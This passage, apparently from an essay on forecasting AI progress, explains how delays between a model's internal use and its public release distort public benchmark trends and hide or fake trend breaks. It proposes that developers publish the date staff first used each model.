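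### Models that outsiders never see

All these methods use scores that companies choose to make public. A constant delay between a model's first internal use and its release only shifts the public trend later without changing its slope, so breaks appear late by the length of the delay. dprkay found that two internal versions of Anthropic's models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher on the company's index than public models from the same date, a lead equal to about three weeks of progress.

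A changing delay is much more serious. Suppose AI companies keep improving their models by 14 points a year but become more cautious about releasing them, so the delay grows from nothing to six months over one year. At the end of that year, the best public model is the one that was best internally six months earlier. The public record has therefore risen by 7 points instead of 14, almost exactly the slowdown in the worked example, and the CUSUM would raise an alarm about as soon as it did there. If the companies then cleared the backlog over the following year, the public record would rise by 21 points, and forecasters would see an acceleration even though the models had improved at a constant rate.

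Public data can also miss a real break. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outside evaluators reduce the problem but don't remove it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even METR's team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

When a developer keeps its models private, outsiders can still use its chips, electric power and revenue to judge whether it could be training a much larger model. They can't tell from these how good that model is, or how much it is helping to build the next one.

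Developers could easily fix part of this problem by publishing, with each model they release, the date their staff first used it. Forecasters could then plot scores against that date, and a growing delay before release would no longer look like a slowdown. They would still get scores late, and would get none for models that companies never released.
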